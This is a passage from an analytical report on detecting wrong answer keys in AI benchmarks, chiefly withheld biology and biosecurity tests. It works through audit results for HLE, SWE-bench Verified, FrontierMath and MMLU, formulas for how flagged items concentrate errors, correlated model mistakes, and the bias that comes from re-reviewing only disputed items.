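How often this happens depends on how separate the abilities of current models are, and the evidence is mixed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues found no clear sign that the subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam measure different abilities, although their panel was too small to rule out minor differences. Neither result establishes whether book knowledge and practical lab judgment are separate abilities within biology. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that methods that assume a single ability cannot detect when it mixes several, so a checker can't use them to answer this question.

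Safety tests are a clearer case of separate traits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports three distinct abilities behind 134 models' results on eight benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test that penalises needless refusals, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Those correlations would be negative even if every key in all three tests were right. Correct keys on HPCT could also produce negative correlations if the strongest models refused the most dangerous items and the evaluator scored refusals as wrong.

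Hardy and colleagues warn that their method may flag too many items on a test that measures several distinct abilities, and recommend running it separately within each topic. HPCT has only 100 items, so each topic would have few. Another option is to look for differential item functioning, as *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does for a safety benchmark. This means comparing models that have the same estimated ability but come from different groups, such as different developers, and looking for items on which one group still does better. The comparison won't explain the difference, but if equally able models from different developers perform differently on an item, the checker should look at filters and training data before concluding that the key is wrong.

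## What experts found when they rechecked questions that models missed

Two teams have asked experts to recheck only the items that models had missed or disputed, and each found that roughly half were faulty. Neither test was about biology, and both are easier to check than a question about why a cell culture died. Other teams rechecked whole tests or random samples, so their figures show how common faults are among all of a test's items.

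### Audits limited to missed or disputed items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must repair a fault in real software. Hidden tests serve as the answer key by checking whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that even the most capable programmer or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

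In 49 of the 82, the hidden tests require a detail that a correct repair doesn't need. One set of tests requires a function name that isn't in the task description, so a working repair fails unless the model happens to pick the same name. In another 26, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. A WCB rubric could be faulty in the same way if it required a point that the question doesn't ask for.

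These faults had survived an earlier expert review. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently check each of 1,699 candidate tasks for such problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 that passed. Peer review before release is therefore weak evidence that a test is free of faults, even in a field where reviewers can run the code.

The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Even if all of those were sound, about 16% of the whole test would be faulty. The true share could well be higher, because OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, as NeuronFeed reports. OpenAI had recommended that test as a replacement.

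A faulty key also doesn't always produce a miss. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning shows that it remembered the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the tests require but the task description omits. A checker who looked only at misses wouldn't flag a task like that. Such recall should be less common on a withheld test if the items have stayed out of the training data.

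Models did less well in an older study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 160 examples from each of four public datasets in which people had labelled whether one text is factually consistent with another. They pooled the answers of four models, including GPT-4, and picked out the examples where the pooled answer differed from the label. Two of the researchers judged these independently, in shuffled order and without seeing the label or the models' answer, then discussed any they disagreed on. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

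| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts judged wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| Total | 182 | 84 | 46% |

The models were wrong in just over half of the disputes, and in nearly three quarters of those on the paraphrases. But when the pooled models gave their own answer a probability above 95%, more than two thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so their counts exclude any mistakes that the models and the human labellers shared.

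Two of the four models were small even for 2024, and a current panel would probably produce fewer false disputes. The variation between datasets seems more important for biology tests. With the same panel and the same experts, shares ranged from 28% to 62% across datasets, so it is risky to apply one test's rate to another.

### Audits that did not start from misses

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps almost entirely private. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. A month later, it released a corrected version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

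This is a share of the whole test, so it should be compared with the 16% minimum for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59%. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, had a slightly lower error rate (19 of 50, or 38%) than those in the lower tiers (128 of 300, or 43%), but their errors may also be the hardest to spot.

Before the review, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and used 10% as a conservative estimate. An earlier second review of 35 problems had already found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions, according to the website systems-analysis.ru. FrontierMath resembles the withheld biology tests in that specialists wrote the items, other specialists reviewed them blind, and few outsiders ever saw them. Even Epoch AI's conservative estimate was too low by a factor of four, so SecureBio's keys could also contain more errors than anyone there suspects.

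Fixing errors in FrontierMath problems raised all models' scores and left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

AI reviewers can also find faults that don't cause models to miss questions. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, the blogger jonathanpgabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, reference solution and tests for each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that models carry out on a computer's command line. Claude rated how well the tests covered each task on a scale of one to five, and 15 tasks got three or less. The blogger judged two of these to be false alarms, lacked the expertise to judge three, and confirmed faults in the other ten. In the task with the lowest rating, the model is supposed to recover lost changes to a website, but it can simply copy the finished files from a folder it has access to. A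 biology item whose wording gives away the answer has the same sort of fault, and strong models would get it right every time.

Random sampling gives the best estimate of how common faults are. Gema, Leang and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024) drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and 14 experts checked all 5,700. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. But in the virology section, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, and about 30% had a wrong key. Many of the questions with wrong keys are simple, and the researchers suspect that the errors arose when the questions were extracted from a textbook. The virology results are therefore a poor guide to error rates on VCT, whose authors wrote their own questions.

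The virology questions show how well a model's misses can identify faulty questions. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on those without faults. If both scores applied to the same 100 questions, the model matched the key on 40 of the 43 sound questions and 17 of the 57 faulty ones. It would then have missed 43 questions, 40 of them faulty. An expert who reread only those 43 would have checked just three sound questions, but would have overlooked the 17 faulty ones where the model matched the key.

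These were close to ideal conditions for the method, with easy questions, a strong model and a great many faults.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Conditions were much less favourable on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), where models had to fail each question before it could enter the test. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and 2,500 of those became the public test. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each.

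The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. However, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the preprint on the test, reports that their instructions did not require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A question submitted with a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of being missed by the models and a fair chance of passing review.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed answers that looked wrong when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then checked the answers with human experts and its own AI tools. The Decoder reported that about 29% of the questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse's estimate had a margin of 3.7 points and covered only questions without images. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth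 in 2002, and the answer key was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models get wrong.

Scale AI responded in September 2025 with a revised preprint and its own review. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, experts disagreed with about 18% of the keys. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule Scale AI considered close to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to depend on how many experts have to object. Scale AI added that this level of disagreement is normal for expert material and that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. That is true of medicine, but it conflicts with the organisers' promise that every question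 on the test has an unambiguous, easily verified answer.

Neither review shows exactly which keys are wrong. A published paper that contradicts a key can itself be mistaken, and an expert can disagree with a key because the question lies just outside their specialty.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, including those that later models answered easily. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several strong models also attempted each question repeatedly, mainly to flag extreme disagreements with the key. In-house experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged (27%), repaired 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain.

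The three-quarters figure covers more than wrong keys. The researchers also looked for unclear wording, faulty notation and gaps in the worked solutions, and they classed questions as uncertain if the subject had no reliable way of settling a dispute. After revision, the scores of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 points on the subset where the original question or answer was wrong, and by 7 to 10 points over the whole test. All the researchers work at Alibaba, some of them in the team that develops its Qwen models, so their employer has an interest in the finding that models know more than their original HLE scores indicated. The model answers used in checking may also have shifted some revised keys towards the answers models tend to give, though the specialists' independent judgments should limit that effect.

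HLE is also the best example of a test on which models missed mostly valid questions. The models available to contributors had failed every question, yet 71% of the chemistry and biology keys survived FutureHouse's review and about 82% survived Scale AI's. Most of the questions were too hard for the models of 2024. OpenAI's o1, one of the stronger models then, scored 8% on the finished test.

### How selecting missed questions concentrates wrong keys

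The difference between HLE and the MMLU virology section is largely arithmetic. If 100 of 2,000 questions (5%) have wrong keys, models might miss 95 of them and match the other five keys by luck or by making the same mistake as the author. Selecting the missed questions would then keep nearly all the wrong keys. Better models miss fewer sound questions, so fewer of those would be selected.

| Sound questions the models answer | Sound questions missed | Wrong keys missed | Wrong keys as a share of all misses |
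|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 | 95 | 5% |
| 50% | 950 | 95 | 9% |
| 90% | 190 | 95 | 33% |
| 97% | 57 | 95 | 63% |

As a formula, the share of wrong keys among the missed questions is

wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − a))

where w is the share of wrong keys in the pool, m is the chance that models miss a question with a wrong key, and a is the chance that they answer a sound one. The result is fairly sensitive to m. If models matched 30% of the wrong keys, roughly as Llama did with the faulty virology questions, the third row of the table would give 27% instead of 33%.

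As models improve, the questions they miss become more likely to contain errors. This helps reviewers find mistakes, but it causes a problem for test writers who keep only the questions that models miss. Better models answer more of the sound questions correctly, so those are removed and a larger share of the remaining questions are flawed.

The numbers fit HLE fairly well. Models missed the question in about 13,000 of 70,000 submission attempts, or 19%. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and models missed 95% of those, about 26% of the questions that reached human reviewers would have wrong keys. That lies between Scale AI's estimate of 18% and FutureHouse's of 29%, so contributors didn't need to be unusually careless to produce this many bad keys. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is a guess, the reviewers presumably removed some errors, and contributors could rework a question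 and try again. Reworking may well add wrong keys, since a contributor who keeps adjusting a question until the models fail can end up with a version that the contributor also answers incorrectly.

SecureBio's web-search filter for VCT probably had a similar but milder effect, because people who search well are more likely to match a correct key than a wrong one. If 5% of the original keys were wrong and all of them survived the cut to 322 items, their share would have risen to about 8%. Test owners also raise the share of wrong keys when they preserve headroom (the part of a test that current models still fail) by retiring questions that every model now answers.

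When models get nearly everything right, few questions are left to recheck. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on the 198 questions, so it misses about seven. Land and Bikel's statistical test flagged a similar number of GPQA keys, six, though the two groups need not overlap. Even if the keys to all seven missed questions were wrong, they would make up less than 4% of the set. The model could also match other wrong keys, since the questions have been public for years and it may have learned some of the published answers.

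A checker cannot assume that the last few questions a model misses all have wrong answer keys. Epoch AI mentions a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. It is "something of a trick question", and people get it wrong too.

VCT is far from that stage. GPT-6.2 Astra misses about 126 of its 322 items, or 39%. If 5% of the keys were wrong, 16 items would be affected, and the model would miss about 15 of them. Only 12% of its misses would then come from wrong keys, and a virologist who reviewed every miss would check about seven sound keys for each wrong one. Reviewing only the items on which several strong models repeatedly give the same alternative answer should improve that ratio, but nobody has published a measurement of the improvement on a withheld biology test.

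## Telling a wrong key from a missing or superior ability

An expert re-reviewing a flagged item has to work out why the models disagree with the key. In an invented example, a student tracks the growth of baker's yeast in a flask by measuring how cloudy the liquid is. By the afternoon the readings have stopped rising, and the test-taker has to explain why. According to the key, the yeast has run out of sugar. Five strong models answer in repeated runs that the culture has become too dense for the instrument to register extra cells.

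The key may contain a careless mistake or be outdated. The author may have overlooked that a reading in the item is far above the instrument's reliable range, or later experiments may have overturned what the author learned.

The models may also lack the practical knowledge that the item tests. If the item mentions that the flask has stopped bubbling, someone who has grown yeast would suspect that fermentation has ended because the sugar is gone.

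The models may instead have used more biological knowledge than the author did. They might combine the strain, temperature and amount of sugar with published growth rates to estimate that the sugar should last until evening, a calculation the author never made.

If the models know more than the author, the key may well be careless or outdated too. The difference between the two explanations still matters on a biosecurity test. The test's owner learns little about the models by correcting an error that any competent student would have noticed. But if only the models could have noticed it, they have the kind of expertise the owner wanted to detect, and the owner has marked their correct answer wrong.

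Experts would still mistake some superior knowledge for error, even on re-review. If they can't follow the models' reasoning and confirm it, they will keep the key, and the models will still lose the point.

### What scores and laboratory work reveal about ability

A high score can't establish that a model is right on the items where it disagrees with the key, because every disagreement is marked wrong. It can still make superior knowledge seem likely. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

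There is better evidence that models still lack some practical ability. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a complete procedure for assembling DNA. The best one, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required a full protocol. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge, and more often left out a check that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely. Such a model could easily miss the clue about the bubbles even if it knows the textbook facts about yeast.

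With ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once. It can solve those tasks, but not reliably, and unreliable answers seldom disagree with the key in a consistent way. The other 14 tasks may be too hard for it, or they may be graded incorrectly.

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either AI models or only the internet, and asked them to complete hands-on laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage for the AI group on the hardest measure, success in all three core tasks, but signs of modest gains on other measures. Some commentators concluded that the models' advice was good enough and that the novices lacked the hands-on skill to use it.

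Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reach a different conclusion for one of the tasks. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and chats with the models. In that task, participants had to pick out the DNA pieces that fit together from a set of 17 and choose a method for joining them. The DNA sequences determine the answer, so finding it requires no manual skill and anyone with the right software can check it.

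| Participants with AI models | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the assembly | 12 | 12 |

The original study gave credit to anyone who had requested the right pieces, even if they had also requested several wrong ones. By that count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right pieces (21%) succeeded at the bench. The notebooks record what people actually used in their last attempt, and counting from them raises the rate to 12 of 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues call this an upper estimate, because nobody knows how the others would have done with the right pieces. They also found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

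Models in the trial thus gave wrong advice on a step with a definite answer, though they were about the same age as o3, which outscored nearly all the virologists on a written test. This is a good reason not to assume that a strong model is right when it contradicts a specialist. But models would probably do better on a test than they did in the trial. Novices often wrote poor prompts, which the 2025 models handled badly, whereas experts have edited every VCT item. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

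### The chance that a flagged key is wrong

The value of a flag depends on how often the panel converges on another answer when the key is wrong and how often it does so when the key is right. Let

- e be the share of items with a wrong key,
- h the chance that the panel converges against a wrong key, and
- f the chance that it converges against a right one.

The chance that a flagged key is wrong then has the same form as the earlier formula for missed questions, with convergence on another answer in place of a miss:

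P(key wrong | flag) = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

If a test has 2,000 items and 100 of them (5%) have wrong keys, a panel that flags 80% of wrong keys (h) and 5% of right keys (f) will flag 80 wrong keys and 95 right ones. Of these 175 flagged keys, 46% are wrong. If h and f are both 30%, the panel will flag 30 wrong keys and 570 right ones. Only 5% of the flagged keys are then wrong, the same share as in the whole test, so a reviewer would find errors no more often than by checking items at random.

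The two chances become equal when the panel doesn't know the subject. Its answer then has nothing to do with the truth, so it contradicts right and wrong keys equally often. Suppose, for illustration, that when the panel knows the answer to an item, it rejects a wrong key 90% of the time and never rejects a right one. When it doesn't know, it converges on some tempting mistake 30% of the time, whatever the key. With 5% wrong keys, this gives:

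| Items the panel knows | h | f | Flagged keys that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% | 17% |
| 80% | 78% | 6% | 41% |
| 95% | 87% | 1.5% | 75% |

The left-hand column shows what a biosecurity test is supposed to measure. A checker therefore needs a rough estimate of the models' ability before judging how strongly their disagreement suggests a wrong key. The test's own scores are an unreliable basis for that estimate because they depend on the disputed keys. The method works best on tests that models have nearly mastered, but those tests are the least useful for measuring further progress.

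A flag can even be evidence that the key is right. People who write troubleshooting questions like cases where the textbook answer fails in the lab. Models that learned mainly from text will tend to agree on the textbook answer, so they flag many correct keys (f is high). If the question writers' own mistakes come mostly from trusting the textbook, the models will often make the same mistakes and match the wrong key, so few wrong keys are flagged (h is low). With h at 20% and f at 40%, only 2.6% of flagged keys are wrong, about half the share in the whole test. SecureBio's web-search filter for VCT probably moved the test somewhat in this direction.

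The same panel can be trustworthy on one item and not on another in the same test. Its unanimous objection to a key should carry more weight when the question is about the composition of a standard growth medium than when it is about why a particular culture died.

### Do models make their mistakes independently?

Agreement among five models is strong evidence against a key only if the models don't share their mistakes. Suppose each has a 30% chance of choosing the same wrong answer on an item with a right key. If they err independently, all five will choose it on 0.2% of such items (0.3⁵). If they always make the same mistakes, all five will choose it on 30%. With 5% wrong keys and h at 80%, the chance that a flagged key is wrong is about 95% in the first case and 12% in the second.

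Real models share some of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for accurate models agreeing more by chance and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

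Later measurements suggest that choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Combining the answers of equally strong frontier models barely improved accuracy on GPQA.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

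n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The correlation was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models would not raise the equivalent number above about 1.8 (1/0.56). They caution that the formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

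These studies count every departure from the benchmark's label as an error, which is a serious weakness here. If a label is wrong and two good models both reject it, the researchers record a shared mistake. If three judges were each right 97% of the time and erred independently, a benchmark with two options per question and 5% wrong labels would make them appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59 instead of zero. Hossain and colleagues' three judges were 92% accurate on average, with a correlation of 0.56. The match doesn't prove that wrong labels produced their result, but Land and Bikel's test flagged about 10% of the items from the same benchmark, so a 5% error rate is plausible.

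Wrong labels could also explain part of the finding that better models share more errors. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a panel of weaker judges and found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random moved the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so most of their errors were real, and the result can't be assumed to hold for judges that are right 92% of the time.

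*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models matched the key on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model matched it on 90.5%. So on at least 6% of the questions, the best model agreed with the key and the majority did not. The best model would seldom match a wrong key by accident, so most of these are probably mistakes that the majority shared, unless that model had seen the answers in training. Someone checking a biology key can look for the same pattern. If the model with the best record on similar questions agrees with the key, the majority's disagreement is much weaker evidence that the key is wrong.

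Adding small open-weight models to a panel of frontier models is another partial remedy. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of three frontier models from different developers was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a difficult biology item, small models may be guessing, and independent guesses don't help show whether the key is wrong.

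Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. A test owner could have experts thoroughly confirm some keys, then count how often the panel converges against them, which estimates f directly. If the panel converged against 2 of 50 confirmed keys, the estimate would be 4%, but a rough one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. Across that interval, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance that a flagged key is wrong would fall from 89% to 23%.

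### Evidence that separates the explanations

Agreement among the models can't settle a dispute on its own, so the next step is to look for evidence that their shared training is unlikely to have shaped. The available evidence varies by question, as shown by two of the GPQA questions that Land and Bikel's test flagged. One asks for the most common hard-to-spot sources of wrong results in genomics. The key lists mismatched versions of the reference genome and faulty conversion of gene identifiers. The strong models add a third, confusion between files in which a chromosome is named "chr1" and files in which it is named "1". The other asks what a researcher would see first under the microscope after adding labelled stem cells to a mouse embryo.

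A reviewer can use published literature to settle a dispute that hinges on a general fact. For example, the reviewer can check the manual for the yeast student's instrument to find the range in which its readings are reliable, without trusting either the author or the models. On the genomics question, the reviewer can confirm from the literature that chromosome names cause trouble, but probably can't determine whether they are among the most common hard-to-spot causes. VCT should contain few items whose answers a reviewer can look up, because of the web-search filter, but a reviewer who knows the models' proposed answer can search more precisely than someone who has only the question.

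A reviewer can also ask the models for their sources. A real paper that measured the disputed quantity is evidence regardless of who found it, but a fluent explanation without such a paper only restates the model's opinion.

Specialists can help with questions of practical judgment, but they need to answer before they see the key or the models' alternative. A specialist who only misses the key provides little evidence, since virologists miss most VCT keys. A specialist who independently gives the models' answer provides more. Suppose specialists do this 50% of the time when the key is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. One such answer then raises the chance that a flagged key is wrong from 46% to 81%, and a second, from someone trained elsewhere, raises it to 95%. If both specialists learned from the same textbook as the models, the second answer adds much less.

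Specialists' answers also help distinguish a careless mistake in the key from superior model knowledge. If most specialists spot the error unaided, the key's author was careless. If they see it only after reading the models' argument and checking its sources, the models' answer drew on knowledge that the specialists didn't have at hand.

Another AI model is a poor substitute for a specialist. Goel and colleagues had models grade each other's answers without access to the key and found that they favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). Different checking methods can still catch different mistakes. *Theoria* (2026) compares a step-by-step AI check of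 reasoning problems with two AI judges that assess the whole solution. At least one of the three was wrong on each of 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of them. These numbers are small, and checking the logic cannot establish experimental facts, such as whether a flask of yeast had run out of sugar.

An experiment can show whether the key is wrong. A technician could dilute a sample of the yeast culture tenfold and measure it again. If the new reading times ten is well above the plateau, the instrument had reached its limit, and a sugar test strip would show whether the key's explanation also holds. The microscope question would take more work, but a laboratory that already handles mouse embryos could answer it by direct observation. Cai reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio has used a wet lab to validate some protocols written by AI models,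 so bench tests of model claims are feasible in principle. Many items about dangerous pathogens cannot be tested this way, and a harmless stand-in organism may not behave the same way.

Checking records of earlier laboratory work takes less work than running new experiments. In the novice trial, the original coding of who had the right DNA pieces was wrong for 23 people and was corrected using notebooks. Whoever wrote a disputed item may have similar notes from the experiment it was based on, and these could reveal a condition missing from its text.

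Changes between older and newer models are also evidence. Later models should move towards the key if earlier ones lacked an ability, as the 2026 models did with several of the mistakes from the novice trial. If the key is wrong, better models should reject it more consistently. The percentages below are invented and show the share of runs in which models choose the same alternative to the key.

| | 2024 models | 2025 models | 2026 models |
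|---|---|---|---|
| Item with a right key | 35% | 70% | 15% |
| Item with a wrong key | 35% | 70% | 95% |

The two items look identical until 2026. Models may first learn enough to prefer a plausible textbook answer over a guess, and only later learn why it fails in practice. They may be at that first stage on the six GPQA items that Land and Bikel's test flagged. A disagreement that grows over a single model generation is therefore weak evidence against the key. The evidence is stronger if the disagreement lasts several generations, but a developer that has to decide about a release next week can't wait that long. A disagreement that fades doesn't always mean the key is right, because a model will also match a wrong key if the answers have leaked into its training data.

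### The plateaus on MMLU and WMDP

The same reasoning applies to whole tests on which scores stop rising. Justen (2025), in *Llms outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times on each of eight biology benchmarks. The top score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold. On the biology subsets of MMLU and WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, scores levelled off well below 100%. Justen suspects that models had little left to gain on these tests and that the data contained errors.

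Faulty questions seem a likely cause of the plateau on MMLU. By 2025, the best models were scoring twice as high as expert virologists on VCT's troubleshooting questions, so they probably didn't stall on much easier ones for lack of textbook knowledge. In the MMLU virology section, the faulty questions described earlier account for most of the gap. The case is weaker for WMDP. Its questions may also have faults, but we can't tell how many from the plateau alone, and some models may have refused questions about weapons.

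Different patterns of misses can produce the same plateau in the average score. If two models each score 85% and their misses are unrelated, they will share misses on only about 2% of the questions. If 12% of the keys are wrong and the models know nearly all the right answers, they will share misses on about 12% of the questions, and on most of those they will give the same answer as each other. Anyone with the models' individual answers could quickly tell these patterns apart, and only the second would justify sending the shared misses to experts as likely key errors.

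Scores from later models can also show that an earlier diagnosis was wrong. GPQA, whose biology questions Justen also used, has turned out to allow very high scores, with GPT-6 Astra missing only a few of the Diamond questions. If newer models made a similar jump on WMDP, most of the keys that the 2025 models disagreed with would probably have been right, although a jump could also mean that the newer models had memorised the published answers. If their WMDP scores stayed flat while they kept improving on VCT, faulty questions would become the better explanation.

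## How rechecking only disputed questions changes the score

Even if experts settle every disputed item correctly, the model's corrected score will usually be too high. The experts review only the items on which the model disagrees with the key, so their corrections can add points to its score but never remove any. If the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the item isn't reviewed and the answer is still counted as correct.

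In an invented example, 15 of a test's 300 items have wrong keys. A model gets 171 of the 285 correctly keyed items right. On the other 15, it gives the true answer to 9, matches the wrong key on 2 and gives a different wrong answer on 4.

| | Items credited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 171 + 2 = 173 | 57.7% |
| Perfect key (true score) | 171 + 9 = 180 | 60.0% |
| After flawless re-review of disputed items | 171 + 9 + 2 = 182 | 60.7% |
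| After re-review that also accepts the model's answer on 10% of sound disputed items | 182 + 11.4 = 193.4 | 64.5% |

Experts who recheck every disputed item review 127 items, of which 114 are correctly keyed and 13 are wrongly keyed. If the experts make no mistakes, the score goes from 2.3 points too low to 0.7 points too high. If they wrongly side with the model on one in ten of the correctly keyed items, the score ends up 4.5 points too high, nearly twice as far from the true score as it was originally.

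Let g be the number of wrongly keyed items on which the model gives the true answer, m the number on which it matches the wrong key, and a the number of sound items on which reviewers wrongly accept its answer. The original score is too low by g − m items, and the corrected score is too high by m + a. Re-review therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if

2m + a < g

In the example, the model gives the true answer on 9 of the 15 wrongly keyed items (g) and matches the wrong key on 2 (m). The benefit of re-review disappears if reviewers also wrongly accept the model's answer on five of the 114 sound items (about 4%). A weaker model might give the true answer on only 3 of the 15 items and match the wrong key on 5, because it shares the misconceptions behind the key. Even flawless re-review would then make its score less accurate, raising it from two items too high to five too high.

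The answer key can improve even when the score doesn't. If re-review is flawless, only 2 of the original 15 wrong keys remain, which benefits any model tested later. If reviewers wrongly accept the model's answer one time in ten, the key still has about 13 errors, 2 old and 11 new. That is slightly fewer than before, but all of them now match the model's answers.

Reviewing fewer items distorts the score less. If the owner sends experts the 13 wrongly keyed items and only 30 of the sound ones, the same 10% error rate adds three false acceptances, and the score is 61.7%. The error rate for those 30 may be higher than 10%, though. If the owner picked them because several models agree on one alternative answer, that answer probably tempts experts too.

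In a study of factual-consistency labels by Nahum and colleagues, experts' corrections raised the pooled models' agreement with the 640 labels from 72% to 85%. If 5% of the 458 labels that nobody rechecked were wrong, the pooled models' true accuracy would be about 81%, and nearly four of the 13 points gained would come from leaving those errors uncorrected.

The new labels also changed the ranking of individual models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73% and dropped from second place to eighth out of nine on their main measure. Its lower score may be more accurate, because it may have learned the original labellers' mistakes. But the experts looked only at labels that the panel disputed, so DeBERTa-v3 would have received no credit for correctly rejecting a label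 that the panel accepted.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Microbiologists had the same problem in the 1990s with tests for chlamydia, a bacterial infection. The reference method was growing the bacteria from a patient's sample in cell culture. New tests that copied and detected the bacteria's DNA could find infections that culture missed, so when microbiologists compared the new tests with culture, they counted some correct results as false alarms.

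The usual remedy was to run one or more further tests on the samples that were positive on the new test and negative on culture. If the further tests confirmed the infection, laboratories reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy. Green, Black and Johnson describe this procedure, called discrepant analysis, in a 1998 evaluation of the bias it causes. On a biology test for AI models, the model corresponds to the new test, the answer key to culture, and the experts to the further tests.

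Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the recalculated sensitivity and specificity were too high, and would be too high even if the test that settled the disputes were perfect. Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfected people whom it correctly clears.

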